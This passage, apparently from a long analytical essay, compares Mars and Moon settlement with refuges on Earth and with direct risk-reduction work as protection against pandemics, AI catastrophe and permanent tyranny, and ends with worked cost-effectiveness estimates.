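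It is much less clear how well any of this would work. Closer government oversight of AI companies might stop a chief executive from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. Publishing detailed plans for a coup could prompt someone to attempt one. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the problem in mind instead of working on it directly, although it thinks the few well placed to help should probably do so. The field is so small that one more researcher would expand it noticeably, but that person could still achieve little or do harm.

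### A range for the risk and the survival share

Caplan's 5% estimate can provide the lower end of a range for the coming century. Spread evenly over ten centuries, it is about 0.5% per century. The estimate covers regimes that last at least a thousand years, so if half of them eventually fell, the chance of a permanent one would be about 0.25% per century.

The upper end can be the roughly 3% left over in Ord's total, which makes the range 0.25% to 3%. The evidence for both ends is poor. The lower end is based on a guess that Caplan made long before modern AI, and the upper end also has to cover every unforeseen danger. Someone convinced by the argument about AI-enabled coups could reasonably choose a higher figure.

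A settlement counts towards the survival share only if it is politically independent when the regime takes control of Earth, keeps the regime out afterwards, and avoids a permanent tyranny of its own. The share is the product of these three probabilities.

| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Independent when the regime takes Earth | 40% | 80% |
| Stays outside its control | 15% | 60% |
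| Avoids a permanent tyranny of its own | 70% | 90% |
| **Survival share** | **4%** | **43%** |

The share of cases in which a settlement would escape permanent tyranny is 5% to 45%, rounded, which fits Ord's view that tyranny is partly correlated between planets. Cutting the risk of permanent tyranny by 1% through direct work would do as much good as raising the chance of a ready settlement by about two percentage points if the share is 45%, or by 20 points if it is 5%.

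The second row matters most because it covers both whether the regime would want to conquer Mars and whether it could. All six inputs are guesses, based on even less evidence than the pandemic inputs. Ships and quarantines provide some evidence about pandemics, but nobody has ever governed a permanent settlement in space, from Earth or from inside it.

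## When a settlement could survive without Earth, and what refuges on Earth offer

The survival shares for pandemics, AI and tyranny all assume a settlement that can live without Earth, which nobody has built. Astronauts on the International Space Station would run out of food within a year if cargo ships stopped coming. A Mars base that relied on deliveries would not survive a catastrophe that destroyed Earth, however many people lived there, because the deliveries would end too. Musk has proposed much the same test for a city on Mars, which is whether it would die out if the ships stopped coming.

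### What settlers would have to make

Air and water are probably the easiest needs for a settlement to meet without Earth. Between 2021 and 2023, a NASA instrument on the Perseverance rover made oxygen from the carbon dioxide in Martian air. At its best it made 12 grams an hour, about a third of what one person needs. Equipment on the space station recovers 98% of the crew's water, and settlers on Mars could replace the rest from ice.

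In *The Case for Mars* (1996), the engineer Robert Zubrin argues that settlers could make fuel, plastics and fertiliser from local materials, because Mars has carbon, nitrogen, hydrogen and oxygen in usable forms and industry has used the necessary chemistry for a century. The Moon is much poorer in carbon and nitrogen. Zubrin is right about the chemistry, but the pumps, seals and sensors in a chemical plant wear out, and the settlers would have to make replacements too.

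Growing food in a sealed space is hard. *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (Nick D and Rob S, 2019) describes Biosphere 2, a three-acre greenhouse in Arizona where eight people sealed themselves in from 1991 to 1993. Over 16 months, bacteria in the rich soil reduced the oxygen in the air from 20.9% to 14.5%. The crew had trouble climbing stairs and doing simple arithmetic until a team outside pumped in more oxygen. William Dempster, the project's chief engineer, told Nick D and Rob S that a shelter which also had to supply its own energy and outside conditions would be "orders of magnitude more challenging".

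Computer chips may be the hardest thing to replace. A modern chip factory costs more than $10 billion, and its most advanced machines have over 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Settlers could manage with much simpler chips, like those of the 1970s, but even these need extremely pure silicon and many chemicals.

They could also bring a stockpile. If each of 10,000 settlers used a kilogram of electronics a year, a 50-year supply would weigh 500 tonnes, or five shiploads of 100 tonnes each. Medicines are harder to stockpile because many expire within a few years. A stockpile would give the settlers time to build factories, but they would still need the factories eventually.

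Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children on Mars, where gravity is 38% of Earth's, or on the Moon, where it is 17%. No one has been pregnant in space, and the longest single stay there is about 14 months. In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith stress how little we can learn from the existing evidence, since nearly all of it comes from healthy adults in near-weightlessness close to Earth.

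Radiation is better understood. NASA's Curiosity rover measured radiation on the surface of Mars at roughly 100 times the natural background on Earth. A few metres of soil would block most of it, so families would probably live underground.

The Weinersmiths want decades of research on reproduction and closed habitats, followed by a large settlement instead of a small, fragile one. They also argue that Earth after a nuclear war or severe climate change would still be a better place to live than Mars. This is a strong objection to settlement as insurance against environmental damage, but it is weaker for a pathogen, which could kill people everywhere without damaging the air or farmland.

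A reader of Anders Sandberg's Practical Ethics essay *The goodness of being multi-planetary* points out that Antarctica has air, ice and normal gravity, yet no colony there supports itself. This is suggestive, though a treaty bans mining in Antarctica, and the research stations have never needed to do without outside supplies.

### How many people it would take

*Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Jean-Marc Salotti, 2020) gives a minimum of 110 people, based on a count of working hours. A lone settler would have to do every job and would not have enough time. As the group grows, people can share things like a greenhouse or an oxygen plant, so the work per person falls. At 110 people, the hours available match the hours needed.

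The estimate of 110 people is only as reliable as the guesses about how long each job takes. It also takes little account of skills. The group would have to include surgeons, metalworkers, chemists and electricians, and one accident could kill the only person who could do an essential job.

Estimates based on genetics can be larger. In 2014, the anthropologist Cameron Smith estimated that a group isolated for several generations on an interstellar voyage should start with at least 14,000 people to avoid inbreeding and recover from a disaster on the way. Frozen sperm and embryos would allow a smaller group. Smith's figure does not account for how many people are needed to run industries such as steelmaking.

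Musk's figure of one million people is meant to cover industry. It's a rough judgement, not the result of a model, and it might be too low. Iceland has nearly 400,000 people and imports its cars and computers. The United States has over 300 million and still buys its most advanced chip-making machines from the Netherlands. But these countries import because it is cheaper, so their imports don't show what a million people could make if they had to. Robots would also reduce the number of workers needed.

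For a settlement to reach a million people soon, most of them would have to fly there, because a small founding group would grow too slowly. A population of 10,000 growing by 2% a year would take more than 230 years to reach a million. In a 2017 paper, Musk suggested ships with 100 passengers each, which means 10,000 flights, and thought the city would take 40 to 100 years from the first ship. Ships can leave only every 26 months, so about 220 to 540 would have to leave at each opportunity.

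### Plans for the Moon and Mars

In February 2026, Musk put the Moon ahead of Mars in SpaceX's plans. The Independent's *Elon Musk shifts focus to 'self-growing city' on the moon* reports that he had called the Moon "a distraction" a year earlier. Gamereactor's *Everything you need to know about Musk's plan* reproduces his explanation that ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days, so engineers can learn from their mistakes much faster than with Mars. He thought a "self-growing city" might take less than ten years on the Moon and more than twenty on Mars.

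This is a good reason to practise on the Moon, but the Moon is the worse choice as insurance. It lacks some materials that settlers would need, and an infected crew could land there before anyone felt ill.

Earlier dates have slipped, which is a reason for caution about the new ones. In 2020 Musk was confident of landing people on Mars by 2026 and wanted to send an uncrewed ship within two years, according to Dagens' *Musk pivots from Mars to the Moon in SpaceX's latest vision*. NASA has also moved its dates. NDTV's *Moon Before Mars?* reported early in 2026 that astronauts would land on the Moon in mid-2027, but in October NASA described that mission, Artemis III, as a test in Earth orbit and said a landing would follow in 2028.

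| Goal | Earlier date | Date as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX sends an uncrewed ship to Mars | 2022, then the end of 2026 | 2028 |
| SpaceX lands people on Mars | 2026 | none; work on a city to start in 2031–2033 |
| SpaceX lands an uncrewed Starship on the Moon | March 2027 | late 2027 |
| NASA lands astronauts on the Moon | mid-2027 | 2028 |
| NASA has a lasting presence on the Moon | about 2030 | 2032 |

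In February 2026, SpaceX set a target of March 2027 for an uncrewed Moon landing. By October the target was late 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA*, so the landing was still about as far off as it had been in February. SpaceX had also not yet shown that it could transfer very cold fuel between ships in orbit, which its plans for both the Moon and Mars require. NASA's safety advisers worried that the landers might not be ready.

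In its prospectus, published in May 2026, SpaceX promises Musk a billion shares if the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people. The prospectus gives no timetable for the colony. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Won't Get Paid His New SpaceX Bonus* reports that SpaceX concedes in the prospectus that much of the technology does not yet exist on the necessary scale. According to Antena 3's *Elon Musk ar putea primi 1 miliard de acțiuni SpaceX*, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave SpaceX a less than 20% chance of sending people to Mars by 2030. NDTV's *SpaceX's IPO Bonus For Musk Has One Condition* reports that most experts think a million settlers are at least decades away.

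Musk hopes to take up to tens of thousands of people to a base on the Moon within ten years, a number he admitted was outrageous when only about a dozen people have ever been there (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). He has also told investors that SpaceX will build satellite factories on the Moon (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). If the factories made money, their customers would be paying for some of the industry that settlers need.

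NASA's plan is much smaller. In March 2026 NASA paused work on Gateway, a planned space station near the Moon, to focus on a base at the lunar south pole. Flying's *NASA's $30B Plan to Build a Moon Base* puts the cost at $20–30 billion over ten years and the last of the three phases in 2033–2036. NASASpaceflight (2026) calls the result "semi-permanent". Crews would come and go, and their supplies would come from Earth, so the base would not be insurance against any existential risk. It could still teach engineers how to deal with lunar dust and long periods of darkness, which NASA lists among the main difficulties in ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026).

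### Outlasting a disaster and going home

A settlement could be useful before it was fully self-sufficient, because settlers with a few years of supplies could wait out an ordinary pandemic and return to Earth. A commenter on *Security Among The Stars* thinks a colony would need only enough fuel and ships for a couple of trips back, and could begin to offer this protection by 2050 or 2060.

The settlers would have to launch and land those ships without help from Earth, and there would have to be enough people to start again. People born on Mars might find the return very hard, because on Earth they would weigh 2.6 times what they were used to. In the first decades nearly everyone would have grown up on Earth, so in this one respect a young settlement would be better able to resettle Earth than an old one.

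Records would help the survivors rebuild. Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022), in *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, propose an archive on the Moon with about 30 million books and 85 million journal articles. Engineers could load these before launch and send new ones by laser. In a 2013 test, NASA sent data towards the Moon at about 20 megabits a second, and at that rate a year's new books and articles would take about seven weeks to send. But a manual on making antibiotics is of limited use to people without a laboratory, and Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that recovery would still depend on how self-sufficient the settlers were.

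This partial protection works only if the danger on Earth goes away. It would be useless against a hostile AI system, a permanent world government or a pathogen that survived in the soil.

### Refuges on Earth

Anything that can wait out a disaster on Mars can probably do so on Earth for much less money. Nick D and Rob S, who began on opposite sides of this question, modeled a refuge on the world's largest office building, which would cost about $1 billion today and has room for 4,000 families, or 16,000 people. For Mars, they scaled down Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a city of a million, which gives $1.6 billion to $160 billion for 16,000 people.

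Both figures are too low. Musk's estimate covers only transport, and a town of 16,000 could not support the industry that makes a city of a million self-sufficient. The refuge would have about 400 square feet per person, while Biosphere 2 had about 40 times as much. A refuge would not need Biosphere 2's rainforest, but growing all its own food would still take far more space than an office building has.

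Storing food is much cheaper. At 0.6 kilograms of dried food a day, 16,000 people would eat about 35,000 tonnes in ten years. At a dollar a kilogram, it would cost $35 million. Launching the same food just to Earth orbit would cost about $53 billion at $1,500 a kilogram.

Some refuges already exist. Nuclear submarines make their own oxygen and fresh water and can stay underwater for months, until the food runs out. Their crews are small and mostly male, so they would be poorly suited to starting a new population, but they could survive the first weeks of almost any disaster. Governments also keep bunkers for officials and soldiers.

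Whole countries could serve as refuges too. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson scored islands on factors such as population, resources and isolation in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020). Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and kept COVID-19 largely out for more than a year. It has five million people, plenty of farmland, and schools, hospitals and universities, which no bunker or early Mars base could match. But it imports fuel, medicines and machinery, so it could lose much of its industry if trade ended.

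Food is the main concern in a nuclear winter, when smoke would block sunlight and harvests would fail. The world's grain stocks would last only a few months. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argue in *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014) that people could make up the loss with food that needs little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood and bacteria fed on natural gas. Preparing to produce these foods could save billions of people, whereas a refuge saves only those inside it.

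In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), Nick Beckstead doubts that specially built refuges would often change the outcome. After most disasters, enough people would survive elsewhere to rebuild, and the very worst disasters would destroy the refuge too. In the cases between these, submarine crews, people in existing bunkers and isolated communities might survive anyway, so a refuge would matter only if all of them died and the people inside it lived.

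His argument also applies to Mars, except that a settlement there would survive some disasters that destroy every refuge on Earth, such as the impact of a very large asteroid. Such disasters are extremely rare. In the more likely ones, people on Earth would often survive too.

The overlap could be large for pandemics. A settlement would escape an estimated 50% to 85% of the engineered pandemics that would kill everyone on Earth without refuges. If good refuges would also have saved somebody in half of the cases the settlement escapes, the settlement should get credit for only 25% to 43% of these pandemics.

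### What a refuge on Earth cannot do

Sandberg agrees that refuges on Earth would cost little compared with settling Mars, but he thinks Mars has natural advantages. Every ship would act as a quarantine, the delay in communications would limit the spread of dangerous information, and a weapon would have to cross interplanetary space. A settlement might also protect against dangers that nobody has thought of, which is harder to do with work aimed at one risk. A century ago there were no nuclear weapons or designer pathogens, and Sandberg expects people to keep inventing new dangers.

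Bunkers also protect against some unforeseen dangers, so the main advantage of Mars is distance. Sandberg is unsure whether space is the best use of the money, and he points out that technology for living on Mars could improve refuges on Earth. Work on Earth could also help people live on Mars, because engineers could get a closed habitat working in Arizona first, where a failure would kill nobody.

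In *Security Among The Stars*, Christopher Lankhof expects people to settle space anyway, for adventure, profit and national pride. Those worried about existential risk could then influence the settlements without funding them entirely, for example by persuading a company to stock spare parts or make its own medicines. Lankhof admits that such measures make a settlement less profitable, so companies will be tempted to skip them. He also expects settlement to produce useful technology, and hopes that seeing humanity spread to other worlds would make people care more about protecting it, though this last effect is very hard to measure.

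When a reader suggested that shelters on Earth would be far cheaper, Lankhof agreed that they would be worth having but replied that hardly anybody is excited about building them. Another commenter added that people in a bunker get careless. Somebody might order a pizza and let the disease in, and nobody would notice until it was too late. On Mars, leaving a door open kills people at once, so settlers would soon learn to take precautions. This is a fair point about airlocks but less convincing about quarantine, because settlers who let in an infected crew would get no earlier warning than people in a bunker.

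Nick D and Rob S eventually agreed that both kinds of refuge offer very similar protection and that people should build the ones on Earth first. Their one remaining argument for space was that a settlement is more likely to still exist when it is needed. A government can close a bunker in a single budget, but bringing thousands of settlers home would take years and billions of dollars. However, a government that lost interest might also stop sending supplies, which would be fatal if the settlement was not yet self-sufficient.

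A space settlement's advantage over refuges on Earth is greatest against permanent tyranny. A world government could open every bunker and control every island, but a distant, self-sufficient settlement might stay independent. A bunker would be almost useless against a hostile AI system, and in most cases a settlement would be too.

### Date, cost and chance of success

A settlement could not be self-sufficient until people born there could have healthy children. If the first children were born on Mars in 2045, they would be adults in the mid-2060s, and doctors would not know whether the next generation was healthy until the 2070s at the earliest. Musk estimates that a self-sufficient city would take 40 to 100 years from the first ship. If people first land in 2035, that would mean 2075 to 2135, and his schedules usually slip. A reasonable range is 50 to 200 years from now, unless AI speeds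 up the work.

If a settlement needs 100,000 to a million people, and transport and equipment cost $10 million per person, the total is $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The true cost could easily be higher, because $10 million is the top of Musk's range for transport alone. Governments spent about $135 billion on space in 2024, according to the consultancy Novaspace, nearly twice the older figure that 80,000 Hours uses. At that rate, paying for the settlement would take all government space spending for about 7 to 74 years.

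The settlement might also never succeed. Suppose there is a 15% to 50% chance that at least 100,000 people move to Mars within a century. If they do, there is perhaps a 50% to 80% chance that they can raise healthy generations there and, if so, a 20% to 60% chance that they learn to make everything they need. Multiplying these gives about a 2% to 25% chance of a self-sufficient settlement by 2126. A commenter on *Security Among The Stars* similarly doubts that one will exist within 60 years, unless AI or nanotechnology transforms engineering first.

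| Protection | Cost | Ready | Could outlast | Would probably not escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island nations with good plans | millions to billions | within a few years | most pandemics, nuclear winter | persistent pathogens, hostile AI, world tyranny |
| Submarines | already paid for | now, for a few months | the first weeks of a pandemic or war | anything longer |
| Stocked bunkers for 16,000 people | $1–10 billion | 5 to 10 years | most pandemics, nuclear winter, most asteroids | hostile AI, world tyranny |
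| Settlement that can wait and return | $100 billion or more | 2055 to 2100 | most pandemics, nuclear winter, asteroids | persistent pathogens, hostile AI, world tyranny |
| Self-sufficient settlement | $1–10 trillion | 2075 to 2225, if ever | the same, some persistent pathogens and some tyrannies | most hostile AI |

The dates and costs in the last two rows are the least certain. If settlers needed only 10,000 people and could import a century's worth of chips in advance, $100 billion might pay for something close to self-sufficiency. If children could not grow up healthy in Martian gravity, the settlers would need large rotating habitats, which could cost far more than $10 trillion.

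## Dangers that space settlement could create

Settling space could also make an existential catastrophe more likely, and a ranking has to subtract that danger from the protection a settlement offers. Deudney thinks the danger outweighs the protection. In *Dark Skies* (2020), he counts ambitious expansion into space among the great threats to humanity. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, he wants people to actively restrain this expansion.

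Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, goes through the six ways Deudney thinks expansion could cause a catastrophe. Expansion could create new occasions for war, turn natural hazards like asteroids into weapons, weaken the rules on dangerous technology, help tyrants, split humanity into peoples who see each other as aliens, and produce hazards nobody has thought of.

A critic in The Space Review objects that Deudney never compares these dangers with those of a future without settlement. The critic thinks staying on Earth would be far more dangerous, because a civilisation on many worlds could survive more kinds of disaster. The comparison is necessary, but its result is uncertain, because settlement might also cause new disasters.

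Deudney also warns of moral hazard, meaning that people who believe they have a backup may take less care of Earth. This effect is probably weak, because nearly everyone making decisions about wars or laboratory safety would still live on Earth.

### Steering asteroids

Carl Sagan pointed out that any method of pushing an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Ord considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely, but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. Miners could cause an impact by accident, or somebody could cause one on purpose, in a war or to try to end civilisation.

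Ord estimates the natural risk from asteroids at one in a million per century, which is so small that even very unlikely misuse of asteroid deflection could add a larger one. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody tried to steer a large asteroid at Earth in a given century, and a 1 in 100 chance that the attempt succeeded, the added risk would be 1 in 100,000, ten times the natural risk.

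Steering an asteroid into Earth is much harder than steering one away. A defender can push an asteroid in almost any direction, while an attacker has to find one that already passes nearby and aim it precisely. In 2022 NASA's DART mission shifted the orbit of an asteroid about 160 metres across by crashing a spacecraft into it. An asteroid ten kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, would have roughly 240,000 times the mass. Even if attackers moved one that large, other countries might have years to push it away. Gottlieb adds that bases around the solar system would let defenders reach more asteroids, and reach them sooner.

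Armies would have little use for a weapon as slow as a redirected asteroid. The Space Review's critic considers asteroids far inferior to nuclear bombs, and Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* calls the chance of an asteroid attack "still slight". The people most likely to want such a weapon are those who want to kill everyone. A self-sufficient settlement could survive an attack that killed everyone on Earth, so the existential risk is greatest while settlers still need supplies from Earth. Countries may also develop asteroid deflection without settling space, so settlement is responsible for only part of this risk.

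### Whether distant worlds would fight

The philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known argument that space settlement could lead to war in a 2018 paper. John Danaher sets out the argument step by step in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). Hobbes thought that people without a government fight over resources, out of fear, and to gain a reputation that deters attackers. Torres argues that no government could keep the peace between colonies around different stars. Messages would take too long, isolated peoples would evolve into different species with different emotions, and their weapons might be too powerful for deterrence to work. Democracy and trade sometimes keep countries at peace without a common government, but Torres sees no guarantee that colonies would be democratic or trade with each other.

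Danaher points out that this shows at most that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. How well the argument applies also depends on distance. Gottlieb uses Kevin Kohler's estimate, based on the Roman, Mongol, Russian and British empires, that a government can rule places that messages reach within about three months and armies within about six. Radio reaches Mars in minutes and ships take about six months, so a common government for Earth and Mars looks feasible, although an army might have to wait two years for a launch window. A message to the nearest star would take more than four years, well beyond the three-month limit.

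In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall argues that distance would also remove the means and motives for war. Europe and the Americas could not fight when they had no contact, and Bolivia and Bhutan have little to fight about. Rendall cites a theory that South America has had few wars between states partly because barriers like the Amazon keep its countries apart. Deudney expects the solar system to resemble the islands of Polynesia "with hydrogen bombs". Rendall replies that the bombs would matter less if they took a long time to arrive and the target could prepare.

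This argument works well for worlds that have little to do with each other, but not for the early decades on Mars. The first settlements would depend on countries or companies on Earth, which could quarrel over ice, landing sites and the settlers' loyalty.

Ćirković thinks the defender would have an overwhelming advantage in a war between stars. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, he argues that plunder would be pointless when billions of stars had no owner, and that defenders could destroy whatever the attackers came for. He also rejects Torres's galaxy-destroying weapons, because pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least ten million years and more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if converted entirely into energy. He adds that minds no longer shaped by natural selection would probably lose the aggression it gave humans. However, this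 does not deal with Hobbes's second motive, because a peaceful civilisation might still strike first if it feared that a neighbour could destroy it without warning.

Beams are the most plausible weapon for such an attack, because they travel at the speed of light. Deudney suggests that beams from giant lasers could cross the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles cross the Earth. But a beam spreads as it travels. When Mars is closest to Earth, an infrared laser fired through a ten-metre mirror would light up a patch about 13 kilometres wide. Making that patch as bright as ordinary Martian sunlight would take about 80 gigawatts, the output of about 80 large nuclear reactors.

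A mirror a kilometre wide would narrow the patch to about 130 metres and make the same beam 10,000 times as bright, enough to destroy a habitat, so the weapon is physically possible. A commenter on Rendall's essay replies that the settlers would see such a huge device being built and could attack it or put up a much smaller mirror as a shield. These defences help only if the settlers know what the device is for, and a government could say it was for powering spacecraft.

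A war between planets would not necessarily kill everyone. If Earth destroyed a settlement, humanity would survive but lose its insurance against a disaster on Earth. The war itself would be an existential catastrophe only if it ruined both worlds, or ruined Earth while the settlers still depended on it.

### Diverging peoples and dangerous inventions

Torres and Deudney both worry that settlers would become so different from people on Earth that neither group would care about the other. Gottlieb takes this seriously and presumes that new human species could arise only away from Earth, but he expects people to modify themselves with nanotechnology and cybernetics whether or not they settle space. Ćirković argues that if diversity leads to war, governments would have to suppress it on Earth too, where enemies can reach each other far more easily. He thinks the worst atrocities in history came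 from attempts to impose uniformity. Torres could still reply that people on one planet can at least share a government.

The weakening of rules on technology could matter sooner. Deudney's example is superintelligent AI, which somebody might build beyond the reach of inspectors. Gottlieb finds the example odd because colonists would know that distance could not protect them from a hostile system. He also thinks such AI would probably be developed before the colonies or at about the same time. A remote laboratory could make some research safer, since a pathogen that escaped on an asteroid would be far from Earth's cities.

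Another commenter on Rendall's essay turns the usual argument for many worlds around. Extra worlds help against dangers that strike one place at a time. But if any world could invent something that killed everyone everywhere, such as self-replicating machines that consumed every planet they reached, each new world would be another chance for it to happen. If each of n worlds independently had a probability q of doing this, the total risk would be

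1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1 in 1,000, the risk is about 1% for ten worlds and 63% for a thousand. This is a strong argument for caution about settling the galaxy if such an invention is possible and distance offers no defence, though the argument hardly matters for one or two colonies.

In a 2021 paper on the risks of space colonisation, the ethicist Marko Kovic lists the dangers of giving settlement the wrong priority, of conflict, and of what he calls aberrations. In one of his scenarios, ten billion people live on Earth much as they do now, two billion on Venus have chronic lung disease from a failed attempt to make the planet habitable, and half a million on Mars have damaged bones, muscles and DNA. Gottlieb replies that if these settlers' lives were still worth living, this future would be better than one without them under most moral theories. That is a reasonable answer about the total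 amount of good, but it does not address the harm to individuals, such as children born with radiation damage.

### When success counts as a loss

Some people would object to settlement even if it worked perfectly as insurance. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) thinks spreading into space is more likely to increase total suffering than reduce it. Settlers could bring wild animals to new planets, where most would die young, or create vast numbers of digital minds that suffer.

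Gottlieb explains the disagreement with a thought experiment from David Althaus. You could create a world where 100 people suffer terribly and everyone else lives in a utopia. How many happy people would there have to be for you to do it? Somebody who answers 100 gives happiness and suffering equal weight, while somebody who answers a million gives suffering 10,000 times as much weight as happiness.

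Suppose 99% of people in a settled galaxy are happy and 1% suffer greatly. If one suffering person outweighs ten happy ones, every hundred people add 99 − 10 = 89 units of value. If one outweighs a thousand, the same hundred people add 99 − 1,000 = −901. Expansion multiplies this total, so people who weigh suffering differently can disagree about whether the same successful future is very good or very bad.

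Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* appeals to a more common intuition. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story, the joyful city of Omelas depends on the misery of one child locked in a dark room. Anyone who thinks the city should not exist has a reason to reconsider settling space, since almost any real future would contain more misery than one child's.

Ćirković replies that such arguments rest on negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most or is all that matters, which few philosophers hold. He is right that nobody has to accept this view. But someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would also oppose expansion if they expected it to produce more suffering than happiness, so the dispute is partly about facts.

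Given those facts, Gottlieb is fairly optimistic. Most farm animals suffer because people want cheap meat, not because anyone enjoys hurting them, and settlers with no room for cows would have a reason to improve lab-grown meat. We can infer little from this about digital minds, which may take up almost no room. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz also expect the future to be good on balance, and point out that nearly all its value or disvalue lies in scenarios where people settle space.

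Preventing an engineered pandemic also makes it more likely that humanity will one day fill the galaxy, so anyone who thinks that would be bad has less reason to prevent extinction, whether through settlement or by any other method. Tomasik would let others pursue settlement in return for stronger safeguards against suffering, rather than fight it.

### Near dangers and distant ones

Most of these dangers are centuries away at least. Ćirković complains that Torres treats a colony on Mars and an empire of galaxies as the same project, though communication delays range from minutes to millions of years. Torres might answer that the colony makes the empire possible. But people who have settled Mars can still decide not to go to the stars, and they will know much more about the risks than we do.

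Torres says of space settlement that "the longer the delay, the better". Ćirković replies that natural disasters will eventually kill everyone on a single planet. That is a decisive argument against waiting forever, but a weak one against a limited delay, since at Ord's figure for natural risk, another 200 years on Earth would carry about a 1 in 5,000 chance of extinction. Human-made dangers would add to that risk. Ćirković also reasonably asks when the delay would end, since Earth will always have problems.

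The dangers of the next few decades are mostly on and around Earth. The American-led and Chinese-led programmes both aim for the Moon's south pole, where there is ice. A clash there, or an attack on missile-warning satellites, could start a war on Earth. Bowen, reviewing *Dark Skies*, writes that nuclear weapons could still extinguish life on Earth however many habitats people built elsewhere. Perkovich (2022) worries about collisions that produce more and more debris, and argues that safety on Earth depends on enforceable rules for activity in space. A debris cascade could deprive governments of satellite information during a crisis and make a settlement harder to supply, though it would not kill everyone.

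Countries would compete in orbit even if nobody wanted to live on Mars, because satellites are useful in war. Stopping settlement would therefore remove only part of this danger. Rules against testing weapons on satellites would probably reduce it more.

### A range for the added risk

No range is defensible for a settled solar system or galaxy, because nobody can say what weapons, governments or minds would exist there, but a rough estimate of the added risk is possible for the coming century. Ord guesses that war between great powers contributes more than one percentage point of existential risk this century, including by making other dangers worse. The table below uses one point for great-power war, Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics, and the 3% upper estimate for permanent tyranny. The percentage increases are guesses about how much a serious settlement programme might raise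 each risk.

| Danger | Risk without settlement | Increase, low case | Increase, high case | Added risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | 1% | 0.1% of the risk | 5% of the risk | 0.001 to 0.05 |
| AI or pathogens beyond the reach of rules | 13.3% | none | 0.25% of the risk | 0 to 0.033 |
| Permanent tyranny | 3% | none | 0.5% of the risk | 0 to 0.015 |
| Misuse of asteroids | almost none | almost none | 1 in 100,000 | 0 to 0.001 |
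| **Total** | | | | **0.001 to 0.1** |

A reasonable range is therefore 0.001 to 0.1 percentage points, or between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The low end could be negative, because rivals who built a base together might become less likely to fight. Deudney would probably find the high end far too low. If competition over settlement raised the risk from great-power war by 20% instead of 5%, the total would be about 0.25 percentage points.

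## Calculating the ranking: a worked comparison

The estimates for each risk, for the settlement's date and for its dangers can now go into one sum. For settlement,

risk averted = q × Σ(p × s) − h.

Here q is the chance that a self-sufficient settlement succeeds, p is the part of each risk that comes after the settlement is ready, and s is the survival share for that risk. Σ sums p × s over all the risks. The danger that the programme creates, h, is not multiplied by q because a failed programme could still start a war.

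Direct work that removes a fraction f of a risk averts f × p, where p is the total risk for the century. Dividing each result by the cost of achieving it gives the risk averted per dollar.

### A first pass

This comparison spreads Ord's risk estimates for the century evenly over the hundred years. If the settlement is ready in year 50, half of each risk is still to come. The survival shares below are illustrative.

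| Danger | Risk this century | Part after year 50 | Survival share | Averted if success is certain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 0.01% | 0.005% | 90% | 0.005 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1.67% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Loss of control of AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0.25 |
| **Total** | | | | **1.09** |

A settlement that was certain to succeed would therefore lower Ord's total from about 16.7% to 15.6%. More than three quarters of that reduction comes from pandemics. If the settlement has a 20% chance of success, the expected reduction is 0.22 percentage points.

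Direct work that cut the pandemic risk by 10% would avert 0.33 points, one and a half times as much as the settlement would. A 10% cut in the AI risk would avert 1.0 points, more than four times as much as the settlement. But the 10% is as much a guess as the 20%, because nobody has shown that any programme would cut either risk by that much.

Two of the assumptions favor the settlement. Year 50 is the earliest date in the range of 50 to 200 years, and 20% is near the top of the 2% to 25% range for success by 2126. However, the 50% survival share for pandemics is at the bottom of its range.

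### Adding tyranny, added danger and early AI

For permanent tyranny, suppose the risk is 1% over the century and the survival share is 20%, both within the earlier ranges. Half of the risk comes after year 50, so a settlement that was certain to succeed would avert another 0.1 percentage points, for a total of 1.19. A 20% chance of success reduces this to 0.24, and subtracting 0.01 for the added danger leaves 0.23.

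A 10% cut in the risk of tyranny would avert only 0.1 points. Before counting costs, working on tyranny directly therefore looks less than half as good as the settlement, because the settlement is credited with reducing several dangers at once.

Dangerous AI may well arrive long before year 50. Averaging the fast and slow views puts only 23% of the AI risk after that date, instead of half. The settlement then averts 0.20 points instead of 0.23, a small change because it would escape so few AI catastrophes in either case.

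The early arrival of advanced AI matters more for direct work, which has to succeed before the dangerous systems exist. On the fast view, half of the risk falls within ten years. Someone who thinks AI work and pandemic work are equally valuable therefore has a reason to do the AI work first.

### Which inputs reverse the order

The next table starts from the 0.23-point figure, which assumes AI risk is spread evenly, and changes one input at a time. For comparison, a 10% cut in pandemic risk averts 0.33 points, and a 10% cut in AI risk averts 1.0 points.

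| Change | Settlement averts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| 2% chance of success | 0.01 |
| Settlement ready in year 75 | 0.11 |
| Added danger of 0.1 points | 0.14 |
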